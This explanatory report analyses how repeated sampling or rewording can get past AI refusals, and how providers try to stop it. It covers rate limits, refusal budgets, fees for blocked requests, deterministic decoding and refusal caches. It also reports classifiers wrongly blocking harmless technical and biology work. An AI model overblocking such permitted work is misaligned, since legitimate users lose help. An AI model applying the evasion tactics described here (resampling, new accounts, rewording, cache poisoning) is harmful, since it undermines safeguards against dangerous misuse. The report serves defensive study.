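# System-level defenses that stop users from resampling around AI refusals

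## Why can a refused request succeed when it is asked again?

A refused request can succeed when it is asked again because a language model has no single answer to it. The model defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and the software draws one at random each time the request arrives. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons or with breaking into computers. This training moves most of the probability onto refusals but usually leaves some on other answers. Users can therefore try resampling, which means sending a refused request again, in the same words or new ones, in the hope of a different answer. System-level defenses against resampling are measures that the provider places around the model so that a refused request stays refused when the user sends it again.

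### How a model draws an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities, picks one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A complete answer produced this way is called a sample. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an unlikely pick in the first few words can change the rest of the answer.

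A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the token's probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. Suppose an answer can start with only two tokens, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to compliance, and the refusing token scores 4 points higher. At T = 1 the compliant token has a probability of about 1.8%. At T = 0.8 that falls to 0.7%, and at T = 0.5 to 0.03%. At T = 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token (called greedy decoding), so in theory the same request always gets the same answer.

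Even with greedy decoding (temperature 0), where the model always picks the most likely next token, repeating a request often produces a different response. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12% to 58% of greedy responses were identical from one run to the next, and that the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. This happens because servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat refused to score a pseudo-scientific text in 6 of 20 runs, and in 3 of 20 at a later date. Its results were mixed even at temperature 0. Users also cannot always choose the temperature. OpenRouter, a service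 that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Refusal, then, is a probability that belongs to a request. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines the "elicitation probability" of a query as the chance that one sampled output shows a given behavior. Take the behavior to be a harmful answer and call the probability p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays fixed, N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

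1 − (1 − p)^N.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) work this out for p = 0.01 in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. A single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is about 60%, even though the model hasn't changed. The chance passes 50% at attempt 69. For any p above zero, it approaches 1 as the number of attempts, N, grows, so the model's refusals alone can slow down someone with unlimited attempts but can't stop them.

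The refusal rates that developers publish often cover only one response per request (N = 1). Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* uses this method and gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless-response rate of 98.76% on requests that violate the company's usage policy. The later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.78%, which the blogger thezvi called saturated in *Claude Opus 4.5*. These averages don't show how much resampling would help, because different patterns of failure can produce the same score. With a score of 98.76%, every request might have the same 1.24% chance of a harmful answer, in which case 90 attempts at each would succeed on 67% of requests. Alternatively, 1.24% of requests might always get a harmful answer and the others never, in which case 90 attempts would still succeed on only 1.24% of requests.

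### Fifty requests, a hundred times each

In a study reported in October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, 100 times, word for word, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer. They measured the attack success rate at 100 attempts, which is the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 100 samples.

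The measured success rate depends heavily on how successes are counted. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave 100%. A classifier trained on human preferences gave 80%. A larger language model that graded each answer on whether it refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was gave 50%. One of the researchers read the answers and put the rate at about 42%. When the team sent the same 50 requests once each, none of the three automated methods found any successes.

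Most of the gap between 100% and 42% comes from answers that contain no refusal phrases but are still unhelpful. Some were incoherent strings that included a few words from the request. Phrase matching also miscounts refusals by current models, in both directions. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared phrase matching with a pair of AI judges. Phrase matching overstated the refusals of GPT-5 mini (32.8% against 20.9%), which often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, and understated those of Claude Opus 5 (7.0% against 11.5%), which refuses in a more conversational tone.

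Resampling also gives the evaluator more chances to make a mistake. By the same formula, with p as the evaluator's error rate, an evaluator that scored all 100 answers and wrongly marked 1% of harmless ones as harmful would find a "success" for 63% of requests even if the model had never complied. This is a reason to distrust the 50% figure somewhat. The manual review supports the figure because it largely agreed with the successes behind it, but that review was informal and relied on one author's judgment.

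The rise from 0 of 50 requests to about half could occur even if every request had the same small p. If p were 0.7%, a hundred attempts per request would succeed at least once on about half of the requests, while one attempt per request would still produce no successes across all 50 about 71% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their result does not measure p, and they offer "probabilistic suppression" of harmful answers as a hypothesis. They did not repeat the whole experiment or validate the evaluator. They did show that a test with one sample per request can find no failures even when a hundred samples per request would find many.

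### Refusal on newer models

The 42% or 50% result for Llama 2-7B-Chat is not an estimate for a commercial model in 2026, because the model is three years old, very small by current standards, and ran without a provider's safeguards in this experiment. Several studies of newer models are relevant, but none repeats a forbidden request a hundred times in the same words on a leading model.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, with 20 samples per prompt spread over four temperatures. Depending on the model, the judge's verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts. Some of these changes were between a full refusal and a hedged, partial answer. Counting partial answers as either refusals or compliance lowers the average from 24.9% to 11.4% or 17.8%, depending on the label chosen. Some changes were noise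 from the judge, which gave different labels to identical texts for 9 of 154 prompts on one model. Verdicts were less consistent at higher temperatures; for Llama 3.1 8B, they flipped on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Higher temperatures did not raise compliance, which was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because the answers became less coherent.

Larsen also estimates that a success takes a median of two attempts, but this median covers only the 454 combinations of prompt and model, out of about 3,500, in which at least one of the 20 samples complied. The other combinations produced no success in 20 samples, and might or might not have produced one with more.

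The best recent figures for commercial models are Jordan's, from August 2026. Jordan gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a large pool of public test prompts. Whenever a model refused a prompt outside the harmful group, Jordan sent it four more times in fresh conversations. Between 1.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 15.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of these prompts drew a mixture of refusals and answers. A more permissive rule for borderline answers raises every model's share above 20%, so Jordan advises treating the shares as orders of magnitude and ignoring the ranking. These requests were benign or merely controversial, so inconsistent responses are to be expected. Four attempts are also too few to reliably detect rare successes, since a request with p = 1% would be answered at least once only about 4% of the time.

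Some models seem to refuse plainly dangerous requests much more consistently. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 prompts about harmful biology that any well-calibrated model should refuse, and sent each one five times to 19 models. Seven models refused all 75 times: four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 72 times and GPT-5.4 Mini only 8. A model with p = 1% on every prompt would still have a 47% chance of refusing all 75 times, so a perfect record doesn't show that p is zero. The Claude models' refusals came from a content filter, so they don't measure the models' own p.

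### Why the curves flatten

The formula with one fixed p describes a whole set of requests poorly. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. With p fixed at 4.7%, the formula gives 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred. The actual success rate rose much more slowly than the formula predicts, even though these attackers adapted from one attempt to the next, which should have made it rise faster.

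The likely reason is that p differs from one request to another, often by a factor of ten or more. In Larsen's data, the verdict was unstable for 89% of copyright requests and for none of the 15 self-harm requests, though these categories are rough because Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword. Models refused prompts with obviously alarming words more consistently, and they give inconsistent verdicts where the boundary of harm is unclear. The form of the request also matters. Jordan took 265 requests with unstable verdicts that asked for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. Models never refused 263 of the rewritten requests.

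Mixing easy and hard requests changes how the average success rate rises with repeated attempts. In the table below, a third of the requests have p = 10%, a third have 1% and a third have 0.1%. The last column shows the results if every request had the average p.

| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | Average of the three | One fixed p of 3.7% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
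| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% | 31% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% | 100% |

The easy requests fall almost at once, and after that the average moves only as fast as the hard ones give way.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves this as a theorem. Earlier researchers had tested a method they named Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which they sent many variations of each of 159 harmful prompts to Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B. For most of the models, they found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate followed a power law, shrinking in proportion to k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and b is a constant. This was puzzling because, by the formula above, the same quantity should shrink exponentially for any single prompt, which is far faster. Schaeffer and colleagues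 checked the individual prompts and found that it did.

Let p be a request's chance of success on a single attempt. After k attempts, nearly all requests with p well above 1/k have succeeded and nearly all with p well below 1/k have not, so the share still failing is roughly the share with p below 1/k. If that share shrinks like (1/k)^b as k grows, the average across requests follows a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law appears when the distribution of p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero and, under mild assumptions, only then. Llama 3 8B is an exception that supports this explanation. Every prompt succeeded against it within the permitted attempts, so there was no tail of very hard requests, and the success rate against it rose faster than any power law.

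*Escaping Alignment* (2026), however, argues that the attack success rate does not follow a clean power law, and attributes some of the patterns that others have reported to the limited size of the test sets. There is little dispute about the underlying spread in p. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to estimate the risk over many attempts.

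Some requests are still refused after thousands of attempts, while others have a p so high that a user needs only two or three. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* notes that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the queries with the highest p.

### Same words, new words, new account

People retry in three ways, and a defense can stop one of them while missing the others.

The simplest way to ask again is to send the same words in a new conversation. The formula describes this case, with the same p for each attempt and independent draws. Attempts within one conversation are not independent, because the earlier refusal becomes part of the text that the model continues. Jordan measured this effect with harmless requests for opinions about institutions. Opus 5 answered 29.3% of them when asked directly and 65.8% after it had first received a larger version of the same request,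 which it usually declined at least in part. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. No model became significantly more compliant on refusals taken from public test sets, so this is not a general way around refusals.

A user can also reword the request. Each wording has its own p, so the user can search for a favorable wording as well as draw repeatedly. Small differences can matter a good deal. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit unrelated to harmful content, no requests to Claude Fable 5.1 were refused when forty digits were written compactly, but 44% were refused when the same digits had spaces between them.

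The third way is to open a new account. This doesn't change p, but the new account has no record of the earlier attempts. Every defense that relies on counting or recording attempts therefore starts again from zero, unless the accounts are linkable, meaning that the provider can tell they belong to the same person or group.

### Model refusals and system blocks

So far "refusal" has covered two events. In a model refusal, the model writes an answer that declines the request. In a system block, a component outside the model's answer stops the exchange, such as a classifier (a trained detector that scores the input, the output or both) or a rule about the account.

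On some current models, blocks are as common as refusals. Jordan sent 7,664 test prompts to Opus 5. The provider's input classifier blocked 794 of them, and the model itself refused 790. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no input blocks. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, recorded 3,696 refusals from four Claude models, and 3,674 of them included the provider's notice that the request had triggered a restriction on cyber content. Only 24 contained any text from the model.

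Refusals by the model can't always be cleanly separated from refusals by the system around it. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to score a pseudo-scientific text in all 15 runs through the web interface, but the same version never refused through the API. The model wrote those refusals, but something in the deployment presumably affected whether it refused.

Resampling is more likely to get past a model's refusal than a check on the input, because the model samples a new response on every attempt, while the check receives the same text each time and should return much the same result. With such checks in place, the relevant p is the probability that a sample is harmful and also passes every check.

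Providers can reduce either N or p in the formula. Limiting attempts or charging for them keeps N small. A response cache returns the stored answer when the same or a similar request arrives, so repeated requests produce only one draw. Canonicalization first rewrites different forms of an input into one standard form, which lets the cache match more requests. Classifiers on inputs and outputs lower p, and some providers also send blocked requests to a less capable model. Providers can also monitor conversations and accounts for repeated attempts and stop them before N grows large.

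## How much does it help to limit or charge for attempts?

Limiting attempts slows resampling, and charging for them makes it more expensive. Neither changes p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, so how much they help depends on how small p is and whether the user can get more accounts.

### How rate limits work

A rate limit caps how much a customer can send in a given time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists caps for each model on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, shared by everyone in an organization. Anthropic enforces them with a token bucket, which means the customer's allowance refills continuously up to a maximum, and a customer who has used it up must wait. A limit of 60 requests a minute may therefore work as one request a second. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes similar caps, some of them per day, for each organization and each project within it.

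Usage limits exist mostly to manage capacity. OpenAI says it uses them to stop anyone from flooding the service, to share access fairly and to control the load on its servers. Anthropic also mentions misuse, and it starts new organizations on lower limits partly to prevent fraud. But both companies raise the limits for established customers. OpenAI does this automatically as a customer spends more, and a customer who has paid $1,000 in total may use up to $200,000 worth of the service a month.

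Rate limits as high as Anthropic's do little against resampling. The lowest of its three standard tiers allows 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Opus 5.5. If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success and the attempts are independent, 4,000 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success. The tier also caps output at 400,000 tokens a minute, so 4,000 answers fit in a minute only if they average 100 tokens or fewer. At 1,000 tokens per answer, 4,000 attempts take ten minutes. A separate spending cap of $500 a month in this tier limits the total number of attempts.

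### What a much stricter limit would do

Suppose a provider limited each account to ten attempts a day, and each attempt had a probability p = 0.001 of success. Over 30 days, one account would allow 300 attempts and a 26% chance of at least one success. Twenty accounts would allow 6,000 attempts and raise that chance to over 99%.

The table shows how long it takes to reach an even chance of success.

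| p | One account, 10 a day | Twenty accounts, 10 a day each | 4,000 a minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7 days | 1 day | 1 second |
| 0.1% | 70 days | 4 days | 10 seconds |
| 0.01% | 694 days | 35 days | under 2 minutes |

A daily limit slows users down but doesn't cap their total attempts, because the allowance renews each day. The delay still has some value, since a provider has far more opportunity in seventy days than in ten seconds to notice the pattern, close the account or improve its classifiers. But if nobody is monitoring, a patient user eventually gets the same result.

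A limit that never reset would cap an attacker's chance of success, although the cap would be high for easy requests. In the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 that VentureBeat reported, a limit of ten attempts would have prevented almost half of the successes that came within a hundred attempts, but none of those that came on the first.

Few customers could work with ten requests a day, let alone ten in total. Consumer products can have stricter limits than services for developers, but not that strict. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* sets a limit of 200 prompts per 24 hours for Bing Image Creator, a free image generator. The twenty accounts in the table send the same number together. A limit per account also works as intended only if each person has one account. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* require this of users of its image generator, but a provider can enforce such a rule only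 on accounts that it can link to the same person.

### Budgets for refused or flagged requests

A provider could instead limit only the number of requests that it refuses or flags. Most people would rarely have a request counted, so this limit could be much lower than a limit on all requests. Suppose the limit is ten flags a month, and the classifier wrongly flags one legitimate request in a thousand. Someone who sends 1,000 legitimate requests a month should expect one flag and will almost never reach ten. A company that sends 100,000 requests a month on behalf of its own customers should expect a hundred flags, and will reach the limit in about three days. The limit works for such a company only if the provider can tell the company's customers apart and count each one's flags separately.

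No provider appears to publish a numerical budget of this kind. The closest thing is a procedure described in OpenAI's *Safety checks* and introduced with GPT-5. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model. OpenAI doesn't say how many requests lead to a warning. Its *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar procedure for its most capable cybersecurity models, in which customers temporarily lose access once suspicious activity passes certain undisclosed thresholds.

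Image generators have comparable rules. Microsoft automatically suspends users who repeatedly violate its content policy, and several suspensions can lead to a permanent ban, which users can appeal. It doesn't give a count either. Midjourney sometimes temporarily blocked users who tried a banned prompt, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks porn by banning words* (2023).

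There is a good reason to keep the threshold secret, since publishing it would tell an attacker how many tries are safe. But OpenAI's description would fit a threshold of five flagged requests or five thousand, so outsiders have no N to put into the formula and can't work out how much protection the rule gives.

The effect of a limit also depends on what the provider counts. A limit based on the model's refusals would miss the attempts that succeed. OpenAI's procedure depends on how it classifies the request, so a dangerous request can count against the organization even if the model answers it. Under either scheme, a rewording that looks harmless to the classifier wouldn't count against the attacker.

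### The comparison with password lockouts

Researchers have studied limits on attempts much more closely for password guessing than for resampling around AI refusals. The standard defense is to lock an account after K wrong passwords in a row within some period, such as 24 hours. *DALock* (Blocki and Zhang, 2020) describes the choice of K as a trade-off. With K = 3, many honest users lock themselves out through typing errors or poor memory. With K = 10, fewer do, but an attacker gets more tries at each account, and many people choose passwords common enough to be among an attacker's first ten guesses.

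Blocki and Zhang's alternative, DALock, also takes into account which passwords the person tried. For each account, the server estimates what share of all users have chosen each wrongly guessed password, adds up these shares, and locks the account when the sum passes a threshold. Someone who half remembers a long and unusual password can try many variants of it, because hardly anyone else uses them. An attacker who starts with the most popular passwords reaches the threshold after a couple of guesses.

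The researchers simulated this with real password datasets. In one simulation, attackers got into 0.05% of accounts under DALock, compared with 1% under a ten-strike rule. The rate of unwanted lockouts on accounts that were not under attack was 0.08%, compared with 4% under a three-strike rule. Each comparison uses the rule that did worse on that measure, but DALock also let in fewer attackers than the three-strike rule and caused about as few unwanted lockouts as the ten-strike rule. These results come from simulated users and depend on a good estimate of how popular each password is.

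A provider could weight flagged requests in the same way, so that a borderline chemistry question uses a little of the budget and an unmistakable request for a weapon uses most of it. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, which is a step toward such weighting.

Lockouts also create a new kind of attack. Johnson (2020) points out in *Passlab* that anyone can lock another person out of an account by entering wrong passwords until the limit is reached. Similarly, if a company builds a chatbot on a provider's model and one customer keeps sending forbidden requests, the provider may cut off the whole company. To prevent this, OpenAI asks developers to attach a stable identifier for the end user to every request, so that it can block one person without blocking the rest. The developer then has to stop that person from opening another account. OpenAI also says it currently cannot unblock an individual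 identifier, so mistakes can be hard to undo.

Guessing a password differs from resampling around a refusal in several ways. Only one password is right, and a wrong guess stays wrong, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. Researchers also know roughly how common each password is, so they can calculate a safe number of attempts. From one large set of leaked passwords, Johnson estimates that trying the eight most common ones on a random account has less than a 2% chance of success. A forbidden request can be worded in unlimited ways, many of which may work, and a wording that failed yesterday may succeed today. Nobody has a list of wordings ranked by their chance of working from which to calculate a safe limit.

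A refusal budget locks the attacker's own account and leaves the model open to every other account, whereas a password lockout locks the account the attacker wants to enter. The lockout therefore works no matter how many computers the guesses come from. A refusal budget is more like blocking the internet address that sends password guesses. Blocki and Zhang note that attackers can get around such a block by spreading their guesses over many addresses.

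A limit that lets through only an occasional success would be acceptable for logins, since the owner of a stolen password can change it. The same limit may be too loose for a harmful request where one success is enough, because the provider can't take back the answer.

### Charging for refusals

Providers can also charge for each attempt. Anthropic changed its policy on this within a few months in 2026. When the company released Claude Fable 5 in June, its classifiers were deliberately strict and sometimes blocked harmless technical work. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explained to developers at the time that Anthropic did not charge for a request to any of its models if a classifier blocked it before the model had produced any output.

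By September Anthropic was charging for some of these blocks. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives the current rule:

| Category of the block | Does Anthropic charge for a block before any output? |
| --- | --- |
| Biology | Yes |
| Development of competing AI models | Yes |
| Extraction of the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No |
| Other harms, or no named category | No |

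When Anthropic charges for a request blocked before any output, it charges the model's ordinary rate for the input. If the block comes partway through an answer, it charges for the input and the output so far, whatever the category. All blocked requests, including the free ones, count against the customer's rate limit.

Anthropic says it charges for these blocks to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards "at scale". It describes the target as "coordinated attacks on our safeguards" in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for users of its apps. The company chose the three categories because it finds few false positives in them, and it says the list may change as it measures more.

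SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, goes further by charging a penalty on top of normal prices. According to its *Pricing*, it charges $0.05 for each request to its Responses API, one of its interfaces for developers, if its system catches a violation before generation. The same amount would buy 25,000 tokens of input to Grok 4.7. If the system finds the violation later, the customer pays the usual price of the answer.

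If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, which includes the chance of passing every check, one success costs c/p on average. At an illustrative price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 400 tokens costs 0.4 cents. With p = 0.001, a success then costs about $4 at the ordinary rate and about $50 with SpaceXAI's fee. Either amount would do little to deter someone determined to get one answer about a biological weapon. If other defenses reduced p to one in a million, the same success would cost about $4,000 or $50,000, so a charge helps more when the classifiers are already good.

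Charges are better suited to stopping people who need many answers. Extracting a model's reasoning to train another model takes many successful requests, and the attacker also pays for the failed ones. This may be why two of Anthropic's three paid categories concern copying its technology or developing rival models, although the company's stated reason is the low number of false positives.

The June policy had also let users reword a blocked request and retry it for free. Resending the same words is mostly pointless, as Bricken and colleagues warned developers, but a user could try one wording after another and pay nothing until one got past the classifier. Those failed attempts now cost money in the three paid categories.

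People whom the classifier blocks by mistake pay the same charge. It is trivial for a short question, but it depends on the length of the input and not on how suspicious the request is, so people doing long pieces of work pay the most. At the illustrative price above, a wrongful block on a request with 200,000 tokens of documents and earlier conversation would cost up to $2, as much as 500 blocked requests of 400 tokens each. A program that automatically resends blocked requests would add to the bill each time. Anthropic's checks also cover web search results, files and everything else the model reads, so users of its apps can trigger a block with text they did not write.

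It is unclear how often this happens. Anthropic tells developers that it measures low "volumes" of false positives in the paid categories, and tells app users that these categories have its lowest false-positive "rates". The difference matters to biologists because a category with few users can produce few false positives while still blocking a large share of those users' legitimate requests. Anthropic publishes no figures with either statement, and it acknowledges that useful life-sciences work can trigger the biology classifier.

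Blocki and Zhang describe a fairer way to charge for password attempts, proposed by Golla and colleagues. A person pays a small deposit with each login and gets it back after entering the right password. The refund is automatic because the right password shows that the person is probably honest. A wrongly blocked user of a language model has no equivalent proof, so someone would have to review each complaint, which would cost far more than the few cents in dispute.

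The GlobeBench tests produced thousands of cyber blocks, so charges for such blocks could quickly add up for people with no harmful purpose. Anthropic's exemption for cybersecurity avoids the worst of this problem, but it leaves retries free in a field where a single success can do damage.

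## Can the system give the same answer to the same request every time?

A provider could answer a repeated request with the result it returned the first time, so that a hundred identical requests amount to one attempt. Under rate limits and charges alone, each retry still samples a new response from the model.

Giving the same answer every time would not make the first answer any safer. Suppose that each of many requests has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and that the provider repeats its first answer whenever a request is resubmitted. A user who tried each request a hundred times would then get a harmful answer to 1% of them instead of 63%. But those requests would produce the harmful answer every time, including for anyone else who learned the wording.

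A provider can keep the answer to a repeated request the same by removing the randomness from decoding or by storing and reusing earlier results. Canonicalization extends both methods to requests that differ only in form. Drawing several drafts per request instead makes a bad result less likely on each attempt.

### Removing the randomness

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random choice among tokens. Alternatively, the system can fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software picks the same tokens even at a higher temperature.

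OpenAI, Microsoft and Google do not promise identical answers to the same request. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* offers only a "best effort" and warns that answers can differ even when every setting matches. Microsoft's *reproducible output* describes such variation as "not uncommon", and Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* calls answers at temperature 0 "mostly deterministic".

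The remaining variation comes from the rounding described earlier, which makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, attributes the variation in ordinary language-model inference to changes in batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Many engineers had blamed the chip's parallel cores, which can finish in an unpredictable order, but the paper rejects that explanation because the same batch of requests always produces the same numbers.

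The lab sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The engineers then replaced the model's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When they repeated the test, all 1,000 answers were identical.

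Determinism made the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, a workload that normally takes 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the new kernels and 42 with an improved version. Developers of serving software have begun to adopt such kernels, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

Rounding seems to change few refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared the answers of three small open models under different batch conditions at temperature 0. Automated scoring found a changed verdict on 0.51% of safety prompts. Manual review of 63 candidate changes found that only 17 were genuine, for a corrected rate of about 0.16%. In a wider test of 15 models, 159 changes went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. Kadadekar also reran 55 cases that had changed in earlier tests,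 some of them unrelated to safety. The change recurred in 22 cases with standard software and in none with batch-invariant kernels.

Larsen found more variation at temperature 0, with 4.9% to 12.0% of harmful prompts getting at least one different verdict in five runs. Like Larsen's other counts, this one includes partial answers and errors by the judge. Only one person did Kadadekar's manual review. Both studies used models much smaller than commercial ones, so the rate for a leading model is unknown. Models that reason at length before answering write many more tokens, so rounding has more chances to change a token.

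Users can't always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models accept only the default temperature, and setting it to 0 on earlier models "never guaranteed identical outputs". A user in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message that states the same restriction for GPT-5 mini.

The provider would have to enforce determinism itself, because an attacker who controls the sampling settings can raise the temperature or change the seed. It could do this at an ordinary temperature by computing the seed from the text of each request, so that the same text always produces the same sample. The attacker would then gain nothing by resending a request, even from a new account, provided that the seed doesn't depend on the account.

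An attacker can still get a different answer by rewording the request. If the seed depends on the text, changing a single character produces a new draw. At temperature 0, a small change may not affect the answer, but the attacker can try another. Updates also reset the result, and OpenAI says it may change the configuration of its servers a few times a year.

Ordinary users would lose variety. Someone who dislikes a poem and makes the same request again in a new conversation would get the same poem. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference in general because it reduces variety. A provider could limit this loss by making answers deterministic only for requests that a classifier flags, but an attacker whose request wasn't flagged could still resample.

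### Storing the answer or the verdict

An exact response cache returns a stored answer only when a new request matches an old one character for character. A semantic cache turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns a stored answer if the new embedding is close enough to an old one. Companies use both to save time and money, because the model doesn't have to run when a request matches.

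Prompt caching stores the model's calculations on the input, but the model still samples a new answer each time. It can make resampling cheaper. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists input at $4 per million tokens, or $0.20 if it is already in the cache. A user who resends a 10,000-token request soon enough pays 0.2 cents for the input instead of 4 cents, after an initial charge of 5 cents to store it. Requests under 512 tokens can't be cached.

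No provider is known to cache responses so that a refused request stays refused. The mixed results in Jordan's study are evidence that the six commercial models it tested had no such cache for the prompts used, since an exact cache of refusals would have prevented mixed results.

A provider that wanted such a cache would have to choose what to store. If it stored full answers, one harmful answer could reach everyone who sent the same request, and answers about prices or the news would go out of date. A stored answer could also contain private details from the first user's conversation.

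Storing only the refusal verdict avoids most of this. When the model refuses, the system records the request and blocks it next time. When the model answers, the system stores nothing, so answers to repeated requests still vary. With p = 1%, an attacker has a 1% chance of success on the first attempt, and if the model refuses, resending the same words will not work.

The weakness of caching refusals is that mistaken ones accumulate. Suppose the model wrongly refuses a legitimate question 1% of the time, and all users share the cache. Each new user who asks the question gives the model another chance to refuse it, and the first refusal blocks it for everyone. The chance that the question gets blocked follows the same formula as an attacker's chance of success when resampling. By the 69th user, the chance that the question is still available falls below 50%, and popular questions are the most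 likely to be blocked. The provider could prevent this by keeping the first verdict, whether refusal or answer, so that a question answered the first time always goes through to the model. But then an attacker who succeeded on the first attempt could resample freely.

Separate caches for each account would confine mistakes to one user, but an attacker could resample by opening new accounts. A shared cache prevents this for identical requests, and the provider doesn't need to know which accounts are linked.

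Stored refusals also need to expire, or a mistaken refusal would stay in the cache after the model that made it was replaced. Each expiry gives the attacker one more draw. If the provider cleared the cache once a month, an attacker with a chance of success per draw of p = 1% would need 69 months for an even chance with one wording. That is slow enough, but the same attacker could try 69 different wordings in an afternoon.

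The cache has to compare the whole conversation, not only the latest request, because "Now write the second part" may be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. An attacker can then avoid a match by starting with a different greeting.

### Matching by meaning

A semantic cache could catch some reworded requests, but it makes mistakes that an exact cache doesn't. For example, it might match a question about how to recognize a phishing email with a request to write one. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that correct and incorrect matches overlap in similarity, so no single threshold reliably separates them. *SemanticALLI* (2026) makes the same point about business queries, where two prompts can have close embeddings but differ in the one term that determines the answer.

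Semantic caches can often match a prompt to the wrong answer. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested several caches on 10,000 synthetic prompts that shared a structure but differed in details, such as the item a shopper wanted. An exact cache found no matches. GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, found matches, but all of them were wrong. The paper's own system matched over 97% of the prompts, and about 2% of its matches were wrong. When the verbs also varied, it matched 84% and errors became more common.

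These error rates don't apply directly to refusals. A shopper who wants a lamp needs a different answer from one who wants a chair, but a hundred requests for different malicious programs may all warrant the same refusal. A cache of verdicts can therefore mix up some requests that a cache of answers would have to keep separate. It still has to distinguish dangerous requests from similar legitimate ones, and embeddings seem weakest at that.

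*MVR-cache* (2026) describes a method that aims to increase matches while keeping errors under a limit the operator sets. Such a limit would help with ordinary traffic but would be much less informative about an attacker, who looks for wordings the cache fails to match.

An attacker can also plant a malicious answer in a semantic cache, and the system will then return it to other people who ask similar questions. *Similarity Is Not Validity* cites demonstrations of this against commercial caches. Someone could presumably also attack a shared cache of refusals by deliberately drawing refusals to requests close to a legitimate question until the system blocked that question for everyone. Even if the cache stores only the verdict, a user can learn that somebody has already asked if a stored refusal arrives noticeably faster than a new one.

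### Putting requests into a standard form

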